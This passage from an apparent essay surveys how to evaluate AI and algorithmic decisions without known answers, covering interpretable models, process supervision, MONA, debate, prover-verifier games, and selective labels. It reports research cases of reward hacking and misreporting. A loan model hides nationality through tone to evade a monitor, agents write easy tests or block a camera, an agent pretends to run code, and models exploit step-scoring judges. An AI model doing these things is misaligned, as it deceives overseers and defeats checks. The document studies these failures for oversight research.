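The Rashomon effect also casts doubt on whether an interpretable model reveals the reason for a decision. Rudin and colleagues measured how much each model relied on a variable by shuffling its values among borrowers and seeing how much worse the predictions became. The boosted trees relied most on a risk estimate from an outside source, and shuffling it increased their error measure by 18 per cent. Logistic regression relied most on how much of their available credit people were using, and shuffling that variable increased its error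 measure by 23 per cent. The additive model did not depend on that variable at all, and relied most on the number of recent credit enquiries.

A bank could have two equally accurate models that refuse the same applicant for different reasons, or one that refuses her and one that approves her. Each model's rationale could be completely faithful. If the applicant asked why the bank had not chosen the model that would have approved her, the bank could not cite accuracy as the reason.

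Rudin and colleagues see this mainly as an opportunity. The TreeFARMS algorithm can list every small decision tree that is nearly as accurate as the best one. For one set of criminal records, a tool displayed 1,365 such trees for people to explore. An expert can look through them and choose a tree whose considerations she finds acceptable, even if she could not have described it beforehand. This lets people use the ability Buijsman describes, to recognise good and bad reasons without being able to write the rules.

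But a model belongs to the Rashomon set only if it scores well enough. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that some researchers define the set by how well models fit their training data and others by how well they perform on new data. Both definitions require known answers. The bank has them only for people it lent to, and the hiring committee has none. The committee could train a model on past appointments, but the model would learn whom earlier committees preferred. Robbins cites a hiring system that favoured men for this reason. An interpretable model could learn the same preference, though the committee would have a better chance of noticing it.

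The case for opaque models is also weaker when the correct answers are unknown. Defenders of these models say that an interpretable model may be less accurate, but in the hiring committee's case nobody can measure the accuracy of either kind. The defenders could cite similar tasks that people can score, but the results on those tasks are mixed.

### Images, text and large language models

The Rashomon argument depends on outcomes being partly random. Rudin contrasts this with problems such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the same image always has the same correct label. She says the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems, and that very complex neural networks dominate work on both images and language.

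Interpretable models have had some success with images. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training images. These comparisons are part of the computation, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. However, the network learns what counts as similar, and a person may not be able to tell why it matched two throats.

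Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, make a similar compromise for tables. They take opaque networks already trained to make predictions from new tables and replace the final step with a weighted average of known answers. On 55 datasets, the modified networks performed about as well as existing models of the same kind. Suppose the bank recorded 1 for each past borrower who repaid and 0 for each who defaulted. If an applicant scored 0.43, borrowers who repaid would make up 43 per cent of the total weight. A loan officer could look up the borrowers with the most weight, but he might not know why the network had treated them as similar to the applicant, because the rest of it would still be opaque.

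Neither approach provides an interpretable substitute for a large language model, a neural network that can read and write ordinary text. If a company asks a language model to rank 200 applicants directly, Robbins's argument implies that the company should stop. Rudin has no equally capable interpretable model to offer, since a list of four rules cannot read a CV.

The company could still use a language model to extract each candidate's qualifications and years of experience from the CV, and a short scoring system could then rank the candidates on those facts. Rudin's team did something similar without a language model when it predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes. Its data included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and electrical records from the nineteenth century. Rudin reports that algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed version of the data. The team improved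 its predictions much more by using interpretable models, because engineers could understand them and point out mistakes in the data.

So an institution does not necessarily need an opaque model for the final decision, even if its information arrives as text. How long a candidate will stay in a job depends partly on chance, whether the facts about her come from a CV or a table, so the Rashomon argument may still apply to that prediction. But the arrangement works only if people can check what the language model extracts. They can compare an extracted date with the CV. If the language model instead rates each candidate's "promise" from 1 to 10, the scoring system will be easy to read, but the most important judgement will still be opaque.

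### A presumption in favour of interpretable models

One can distrust post hoc explanations without banning opaque models. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call these explanations "insincere-by-design" because they do not report what actually determined the model's output. In their example, two navy pilots, Maverick and Goose, fly one behind the other. Maverick slows down because of thick cloud but tells Goose that the gap between them had grown too large. That would also have been a good reason, but Goose won't expect Maverick to slow down the next time the cloud thickens, and they may crash.

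An interpretable model gives people reasons they can plan around. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that admits applicants if their admission test score divided by 100, plus their college grade average divided by 2, is more than 3.5. An applicant with a test score of 175 and an average of 3.8 gets 1.75 + 1.9 = 3.65, so the school admits her. Another with 160 and 3.6 gets 3.4, so it rejects her, but she can work out that she needs a test score above 170 to get in next year.

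They also think people should expect more sincerity from algorithms than from judges, because an interpretable algorithm can show exactly which considerations it used. Judges may not know what moved them, so they can't reasonably be required to say. This standard is stricter than the one Babic and Cohen later defended with Savulescu, which doesn't require a good justification to include the reasons that produced the decision.

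Even so, Babic and Cohen do not want to require interpretable models everywhere. They accept that some of the most accurate models may have no interpretable equivalent, and that a simple rule is of little use to an applicant who has to enter 10,000 values into it. They also worry that a general ban on opaque models would hold back innovation. They propose that people use an interpretable model unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. For allocating scarce organs and for criminal justice, they suggest that a ban may be wise even if the interpretable models are less accurate.

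If hospitals allocate organs with a less accurate model because its reasons can be inspected, some patients could die who would have lived under a better ranking. Babic and Cohen think this may be worth accepting so that patients can see and appeal the reasons for their place in the queue. London would probably disagree, because he defends accurate but opaque systems in medicine.

Rudin suggests a ban that would avoid this choice by forbidding an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable one performed equally well. A weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

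Both of her proposals require someone to measure accuracy. The hiring committee cannot show that an interpretable model ranks candidates as well as an opaque one, so her ban would never apply to the committee's choice. Under Babic and Cohen's presumption, the committee would have to use the interpretable model unless someone gave it a reason not to. Nobody could give greater accuracy as that reason, because nobody could show that the opaque model was more accurate.

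## The view that systems should be trained and judged on their reasoning

Unlike an interpretable model, a large language model doesn't show its reasons in its structure, but it can write out its reasoning before it answers, in text researchers call a chain of thought. If a company asks a language model to rank 200 applicants, someone can read the steps that lead up to the ranking. Developers can also reward the model for good steps, even if nobody ever learns who the best applicant was. This is called process supervision, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final result.

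In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, made a general case for supervising the process a system uses, because many important tasks produce no outcomes in time to learn from. A company that trains a system to keep people watching videos gets results within minutes. Nobody can train a system that way to predict a vaccine's effects over 30 years, choose between policies or do theoretical research.

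They also argued that systems will learn to game outcome measures, because tampering with a sensor can be easier than doing the job.

People already trust some work because of how it was done. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its parts and the plan for unfolding them were well understood.

### Splitting a forecast into steps

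Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. She first decides what benefit she hopes for, then searches for studies. For each one, she asks whether the participants resembled her, whether it was a randomised trial and whether it had serious flaws. She discards the studies that fail these checks and summarises the rest. She may never learn what the supplements did for her, but another person could check every step.

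An engineer could split up the harbour wall forecast in a similar way:

1. Find how fast the sea has risen at the harbour's tide gauge, say 4 mm a year.
2. Multiply by the 34 years from 2026 to 2060, which gives about 14 cm.
3. Add the extra rise that published studies expect from faster melting of ice.
4. Add the height of the worst storm surge on record.
5. Choose a safety margin and give a reason for it.

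A checker can compare the first and fourth steps with records, redo the multiplication, look up the studies and dispute the safety margin. She can do all this before 2060, but it doesn't show that the forecast is right, because the studies may be wrong about the ice.

Stuhlmüller and Byun regard this kind of division as the fundamental problem for their approach. Each part has to be short enough to judge soon and make sense by itself. They suggest that a system could also do the dividing, and someone could check that step too.

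### Early tests in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They trained a DeepMind language model on about 7,000 school maths problems. One version learned from final answers alone, by writing many solutions and training on those that ended in the right number. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

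The researchers also trained reward models, which score solutions so that a program can choose the best of 96 attempts. They trained some on final answers and others on solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
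| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising the steps greatly affected the reasoning but had little effect on the answers. One model trained on final answers was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the false statement that there are two days in a day. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the people who marked the solutions often disagreed. For the first row, the estimate ranges from 8 to 32 per cent, depending on whether a mistake counts when only one marker noticed it.

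The reward models trained on answers did surprisingly well at judging steps. Their scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85 per cent of the time, but agreed with the labels used to train them only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, because bad reasoning there is more likely to produce a result that people rate highly.

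Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems, a version of GPT-4 and far more labels. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. From these judgements, a reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and it scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of 20 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the solution scores about 0.82. With 100 such steps it scores about 0.37, so a long argument needs very reliable steps to score well.

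OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared a reward model trained on individual reasoning steps with one trained on final answers. The first chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, from up to 1,860 solutions to each, and the second did worse. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, they scored 72.9 and 63.8 per cent respectively. The models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, with their best reward model replacing the human labellers. Training on steps again produced better results. The paper called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but claimed it only for mathematics.

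Both experiments tested process supervision on problems with known answers, where it is least needed. Uesato and colleagues showed their markers a correct solution to each problem. Lightman and colleagues showed theirs the final answer, and also used the answers to find convincing but wrong solutions for people to label. The researchers needed known answers to measure which method worked better. But a hiring committee has no known answers to check against, and its members may not agree on what a correct step is.

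### Training on results that a computer can check

Since then, many developers have instead trained language models on results that a program can check. A model writes its reasoning, and the program rewards it if the final number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method had raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its researchers had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but gave up because the steps were hard to define and judge, and because the model learned to exploit the separate model that scored them.

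Researchers who still supervise steps have looked for cheaper labels. Math-Shepherd has a model finish a solution several times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the known answer, the step gets a good score. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) has Gemini 3 Pro label the steps, but shows it the correct final answer. Both methods use known answers to judge steps, although process supervision was supposed to work without them.

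Reward models that score reasoning steps also have trouble with unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing ones typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard problem sets. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also objects that a learned judge of steps is itself opaque and open to gaming. It proposes instead that an ordinary program check whether each step meets a stated requirement on its form. Such a program could confirm that a step produced a list of dates, but not that they were the relevant ones.

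*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model that judges proofs in ordinary English, using step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. This removes the need for a known final answer, but only where people can state a claim precisely enough for Lean, which excludes claims like "This candidate shows promise."

### Approving actions in advance

Even if developers reward every step, a system can still learn to use one step to set up a later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for what it does, each action gets credit for everything that follows:

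credit for action 1 = reward 1 + reward 2 + reward 3 + …

Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be:

credit for action 1 = reward 1 + approval 1

The overseer gives this opinion before seeing what happens. The system can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one of their experiments, a language model rewrote an invented loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or refused it from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the recorded answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A model could therefore score higher by encoding nationality in the rewritten text without mentioning it.

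With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model did this through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, although her expenses were almost as high as her income, but expressed doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. The monitor rarely flagged these responses. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the decisions changed too. Under MONA, nationality had no such effect, and the model scored about as well as it could have without using nationality.

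The monitor does not seem to have taught the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it only through tone. They think the model was already disposed not to mention it. Either way, a loan officer could have read every rewritten application and found nothing to object to.

The researchers then passed each rewritten text to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and based approval on how well the copy's decision scored. The hidden signal came back. They conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan looks good beforehand rather than on how it turns out. Such approval suits decisions whose outcomes nobody will see. However, the experiment still rewarded the final loan decision for matching a recorded answer. For the hiring committee's ranking, the overseer's judgement would have to replace that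 reward too.

In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. The version trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it had never seen. A third experiment used a simple grid in which a system could block a camera with a box and collect the same reward twice.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid. In the original researchers' data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases and MONA in none. That version of MONA used perfect approval, which Heath replaced with a learned judge. His best version didn't cheat either, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. He trained for a few thousand steps at most, whereas the original researchers used about a million,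 so the system may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat.

### Debate between models

Checking each step separately can miss a mistake in how the steps fit together. Suppose that a model adds to the harbour forecast that the land there sinks by 1 mm a year, so the sea will rise by 5 mm a year relative to the wall, or 17 cm by 2060. Both measurements and the arithmetic are correct, but the tide gauge stands on the same sinking land, so its reading of 4 mm a year already includes the sinking.

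A second model could point this out if it had a reason to look for mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving it one in 2018, through a procedure called debate:

1. Two models defend different answers to a question.
2. They take turns to argue, and each can attack any part of the other's case.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner.
4. During training, the winning model receives a reward.

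Once the debaters have narrowed their dispute to the tide gauge, the judge only has to find out where the gauge is located. She doesn't have to produce the forecast or check all of it. The proposal relies on the hope that defending a false claim is harder than exposing one.

In their first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent.

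Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in 2024. The debaters had read a story and argued over a question about it, while the judges could see only the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Judges that were weaker language models chose it 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without help.

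Much of this benefit may come from the quotations, which give judges facts they lacked. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with having the judge answer directly. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A hiring committee is closer to the second case, since its members can read every CV. Debate could show them what they disagree about, but a judge who prefers writing samples to h-indexes might reward the debater whose argument matches her preference.

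### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced them for machine learning in 2021, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to school maths problems in 2024. Each round goes as follows:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
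2. A larger model, the prover, writes new solutions in two roles. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.
3. The verifier trains on these solutions too, so that the same tricks are less likely to work in the next round.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions became easier to check. People with little time, who had taken no part in the training, also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Because the helpful prover also had to be clear, it gained less accuracy than a model trained only to be correct.

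After training, the verifier can judge a solution without the correct answer, but the training itself needs known answers to distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones. A company could train a verifier on mathematics and use it on job rankings, but the experiment gives no evidence that this would work.

### Checklists for agents

Developers now build language models into agents, which search the web, run code and take other actions before they answer. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, argue that people should evaluate these actions as well as the answers, especially in fields such as medicine and law. They propose that experts write a checklist for each task and that a language model grade the agent's full record against it.

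In one task, agents had to work out how many points drivers over 28 had scored in a particular Formula One race. An agent built on GPT-4.1 got the right answer but scored only 84 out of 100 for its process, because it added up the points without running the code that the checklist required. A smaller version scored 97 but got the answer wrong. An agent built on o3-mini also got the answer wrong and scored 25, partly because it pretended to run code.

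The study was small, with 20 tasks and 133 checklist questions. The main marking model agreed with people on more than 95 per cent of the questions. Gritta and colleagues say that "answers are less stable than the process" and suggest that checklists could remain useful where answers change or don't yet exist.

But their Formula One checklist relies on knowing the correct race and the five correct drivers. Nobody could write a checklist like that for choosing the best of 200 applicants. A committee could still check whether the agent opened every CV, applied the same criteria to each and took its facts from the documents. If the agent failed these checks, the committee would have a good reason to reject the ranking, but passing them wouldn't show that the right person came first.

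### Sound steps and unsound conclusions

The tide gauge mistake is easy to explain once someone has found it, but in a longer argument even an expert may be unable to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many plausible parts. One of them must be wrong, but neither side knows which, so the honest debater has nothing specific to attack.

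In a 2025 theoretical paper, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras give a partial answer. One model splits a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the exact mistake. They prove that an honest debater can then win without far more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that tiny changes in those estimates don't change the conclusion, and it is unclear how often real arguments meet this condition.

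In a long project, a person who audits one step out of hundreds may not know enough about the others to tell whether that step is useful or only sounds useful. Studying the whole project may take her almost as long as doing the work herself. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as an overseer can accurately evaluate. They add that, under MONA, the system has no incentive to spread a trick over several steps, though it might do so for other reasons.

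### Approval and persuasion

An overseer can reward only what looks right to her. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA leaves a system with an incentive to manipulate its overseer, for example by making a single action seem better than it is. Letting the system explain an action before she approves it could make this manipulation worse. Persuasive answers can mislead human evaluators, and training on a chain of thought may make the chain less informative about how the model reached its answer.

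In one problem from the mathematics experiments, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to hers. One solution plausibly but wrongly claimed that they could exchange the same colour in five ways, one for each colour. There are ten ways, because Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from. The reward model of Lightman and colleagues accepted the claim and the wrong answer that followed. The researchers could identify the mistake because the problem had a known answer.

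Farquhar and colleagues reply that people can usually detect a trick more easily when it is contained in one step than when it is spread over many. They expect developers to combine MONA with methods, such as debate, that help overseers judge each step. Sneaky provers similarly help the verifier by exposing it to persuasive mistakes during training. These replies are reasonable for mathematics, but in hiring the overseer may share the bias that makes a step persuasive, and practice on problems with known answers would not reveal that bias.

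### The cost of reasoning that people can follow

AlphaGo's move 37 surprised almost everyone who saw it, and an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues admit that a system trained with MONA would find such a move "difficult, if not impossible". People who insist on reasoning they can follow may lose the discoveries that make a powerful system worth having.

However, AlphaGo could learn the move safely because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When nobody can define success exactly, a baffling action might be brilliant or exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think the loss is worth accepting when people can trust neither the measured outcome nor their ability to detect bad behaviour. They add that evaluating a plan is easier than inventing one, so a system could still surpass its overseer.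 In January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because developers could probably still detect and correct most cheating.

Competition, rather than argument, may determine whether companies train systems on their reasoning. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers can almost always improve a single measure by training the whole system on it, even if its parts then stop making sense separately. A commenter on Ought's essay doubted that companies would resist this pressure. He thought systems with separate parts were more likely to survive if companies could save money by reusing the parts. When a decision has no measurable outcome, companies can still train on a substitute. For example, a company that can't tell which applicant was best can record whether the manager liked the person it hired, and train on that.

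## Can reliability be measured without known answers?

Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 loan applicants and approves 600. Of those 600, 48 default and 552 repay. Nobody finds out whether the other 400 would have repaid. If an approval is correct when the borrower repays, and a refusal is correct when the applicant would have defaulted, the model's accuracy depends on what those 400 people would have done:

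- If all 400 would have repaid, every refusal was a mistake. The model was right 552 times in 1,000, or 55.2 per cent of the time.
- If all 400 would have defaulted, every refusal was correct. The model was right 552 + 400 = 952 times, or 95.2 per cent of the time.

The bank's records are consistent with both figures and any figure between them. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width equals the share of applicants refused. A bank that refused 40 per cent of a million applicants would still have a range of 40 percentage points.

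A useful model refuses people who are more likely to default, so the default rate among refused applicants should be higher than the 8 per cent among approved ones. If the model could not identify such people, 8 per cent of the refused applicants would also default, 32 of the 400 refusals would be correct, and the accuracy would be 58.4 per cent.

The bank does know that 92 per cent of its approvals were correct, and it may not want to know more. D'Amour, who met this problem as a student advising a small-loans company, points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the two kinds of mistake affect different people. The lender loses money on loans that go bad, and it can count them. Refusing someone who would have repaid mostly harms the applicant, and nobody can count those refusals.

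### Selective labels

Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in a 2017 paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is a recorded answer, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases have one. Courts have the same problem as banks because they learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases him.

Statisticians can correct unrepresentative samples by reweighting them. For example, a survey that reached too few young people can give more weight to the ones it did reach. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that such methods often fail here, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers saw. If a bank has always refused people with a past bankruptcy, it has no such borrowers to give more weight to. De-Arteaga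 and colleagues suggest using the consistency of experts to fill some of the gaps. If every loan officer would refuse a certain kind of applicant, the bank could record those applicants as defaulters. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that this assumes consistent rejection implies a bad outcome. If the officers share a prejudice, the bank could record applicants as defaulters because of that prejudice, a danger that De-Arteaga and colleagues also want their method to help detect.

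The records also seldom contain everything the decision-makers saw. A loan officer may have noticed that an applicant was evasive, and some applicants turn down loans for unrecorded reasons. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses data from an Australian lender to show that predictions of credit risk change substantially with the assumptions made about such factors.

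### Learning from lenient and strict judges

The bank could narrow the range if some of its decision-makers were more lenient than the model. Suppose it picks another 1,000 applicants at random and sends them to an officer who approves 900, of whom 100 default. At least 100 people in his group were therefore bad risks, and at most 200, if everyone he refused would have defaulted too. Because chance decided who went where, the model's group should contain about the same number of bad risks. Call that number T. The model approved 48 of them, so it correctly refused the other T − 48, and its accuracy was

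(552 + T − 48) / 1,000 = (504 + T) / 1,000

If T is between 100 and 200, the accuracy is between 60.4 and 70.4 per cent, a range of 10 points instead of 40. If an officer approved everyone, the range would narrow to a single figure, apart from chance differences between the groups.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences of this kind to compare an algorithm with judges in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). The researchers had records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about 74 per cent of them before trial. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained the algorithm to predict this from each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age.

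Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. The researchers therefore compared judges at the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, as follows:

1. They took the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges. The records showed whether each of these people had returned to court.
2. They looked at what stricter judges achieved with similar defendants. The stricter judges jailed an extra 13 in every 100, and failures to appear fell by 18.7 per cent.
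3. They let the algorithm jail people from the lenient judges' released group, starting with those it considered riskiest, and counted the failures to appear among the rest.

The algorithm could match the stricter judges' reduction in failures to appear by jailing an extra 6.3 in every 100 defendants instead of 13. Jailing the full 13 would cut failures to appear by 32.9 per cent. The calculation requires no guesses about missing outcomes, because the algorithm jails only people whom a judge had released.

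Comparing lenient and strict judges requires cases to reach them more or less by chance. Kleinberg and colleagues found that defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency, which suggests that they did. The lenient judges must also be no better than the others at spotting bad risks. Otherwise, the people they released would be unusually safe, and the algorithm would look better than it was. The researchers report evidence against this too, but the problem could affect any study that relies on differences in leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example in which one judge finds 59 per cent of people liable and another 51 per cent. The harsher judge is also far more accurate, wrongly blaming 5 per cent of careful people, compared with 45 per cent for the milder one. A researcher who assumed the two differed only in severity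 could draw false conclusions.

The study is better known for larger figures. If the algorithm made every decision, it could reduce failures to appear by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people without more failures to appear. These figures are less secure because the algorithm would release some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from similar defendants whom judges had released. They found broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges might have seen. Still, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range when decision-makers may have had unrecorded information, and requires stronger assumptions for a single figure.

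Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law bases the decision on one prediction. They warn against applying the same argument to sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, none of which anyone measures. The hiring committee's decision resembles sentencing more than bail because its members disagree about what should count.

### Comparing two systems without scoring either

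Often the bank only has to choose between two ways of deciding, and this takes less information than scoring them. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out how much less in a paper on which D'Amour comments. Suppose the bank assigns applicants at random to the model or to loan officers who see the model's advice, with these results for every 1,000 applicants:

| | Approved | Defaulted | Refused | Mistakes |
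|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 600 | 48 | 400 | 48 + 400 − (T − 48) = 496 − T |
| Officers with advice | 650 | 60 | 350 | 60 + 350 − (T − 60) = 470 − T |

The number of mistakes is the number of approved applicants who defaulted plus the number of refused applicants who would have repaid. Nobody knows how many applicants in total would repay, but that number is about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the bank subtracts one group's mistakes from the other's. The officers made 26 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the model, whether the model's accuracy was 57 per cent or 91. The bank would need enough applicants to rule out luck. It would also have to assume that repayment doesn't depend on whether an officer or the model approved the loan, and decide whether refusing a good borrower is as bad as lending to a bad one.

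Both systems have to make real decisions for this to work. If the bank just ran a new model on old applications, it would learn nothing about people whom the old system refused and the new one would approve. With 50 such people in 1,000, the new model might have made anywhere from 50 fewer mistakes on them than the old system to 50 more. This uncertainty comes only from cases where the systems disagree, so it may be small even when each system's accuracy is almost unknown.

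### Models that score the same and behave differently

Even if the bank learned what all 400 refused applicants would have done, it could score models exactly on past applicants, but two models with the same score may still treat future applicants differently.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies did almost equally well on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted ones, such as pixelated images. Networks that read eye scans likewise varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that pass its tests equally well but behave differently in use. Underspecification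 is closely related to the Rashomon effect.

D'Amour and colleagues also show the problem in a simple model of an epidemic, which involves no neural network. Early on, the number of infected people grows each day by a fraction of about

β − 1/D

where β is the number of people whom each infected person infects per day, and D is the number of days for which they stay infectious. Suppose one forecaster sets β at 0.3 and D at 5, and another sets β at 0.2 and D at 10. Both get a growth rate of 0.1, or 10 per cent a day, so they fit the first weeks of data equally well. But each infected person infects 1.5 others in one forecast and 2 in the other. In the standard version of the model, about 6 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 15 per cent in the second.

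The early case counts are not enough to show which forecast to use. A doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can choose between them without knowing how the epidemic will end, if the forecasters tell her the infectious period, D, that each of them assumed.

### When experts supply the answers

When nobody can observe the right answer, developers often treat experts' answers as the truth. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives a hiring example in which a model would learn from past candidates whom someone has marked as good or not good. The model's test score would then measure how often it agrees with whoever did the marking.

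For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, watching managers assess five AI tools. All five had excellent published scores. The managers, mostly radiologists, asked how experienced the experts who had labelled the data were, then tried the tools on the hospital's own images. None of the tools met expectations. One that was meant to outline brain tumours marked irrelevant parts of the brain and half the scalp.

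Another tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand, which helps doctors treat growth disorders. No further test can establish the true bone age. Radiologists compare the image with pictures in an atlas, but they use different atlases, disagree with one another and may disagree with their own earlier readings. For the hospital's trial, two senior radiologists read each image and the managers treated the average as the correct answer. In the trial of a tool that sorted chest X-rays by urgency, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from abnormal to normal, which changed the correct answer for the same images.

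The hospital's trials therefore also measured agreement with experts. A poor result showed that a tool disagreed with this hospital's radiologists, who might have been wrong. Nobody would doubt the radiologists in the scalp case, but for bone age, they and the tool may simply have learned different conventions, as one manager suspected.

Even when expert labels are good, a classifier's agreement with them doesn't determine its accuracy. Suppose experts label moles correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a classifier agrees with them 95 per cent of the time. If the experts are right in every disagreement, the classifier's accuracy is 85 per cent. If they are wrong in every disagreement, it is 95 per cent. A classifier that was better than the experts would be marked wrong each time it avoided one of their mistakes. A biopsy can show which moles the experts mislabelled, but no test can do the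 same for bone age.

The wording of the question also affects the labels people give. *Judging facts, judging norms* compares labels from people asked whether something has certain features, such as whether a dog in a photograph looks aggressive, with labels from people asked whether it breaks a rule about those features. The first group's answers implied more violations, so a model trained on them would judge more harshly than people who applied the rule.

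Lebovitz and colleagues think the deeper problem is that labels record experts' conclusions but not how the experts reached them. Radiologists assessing a breast lump combine an ultrasound image with other scans and medical information, while the tool for that task received only two marked areas of the image. The managers discovered this when they compared the tools' methods with their own, after the trials had disappointed them. To do so, they needed only a list of what each tool received, not an explanation of any single output.

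### Weather forecasts and climate projections

A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain can check a rain gauge the next day. After a few years she has more than a thousand results. If it rained on about 70 per cent of the days for which she said 70 per cent, people can trust her percentages, at least for that town and for weather like that of recent years. She can also test a new forecasting method against the old one within months, without anyone having to understand how either one works. Several neural networks now compete with traditional forecasting models in tests like this.

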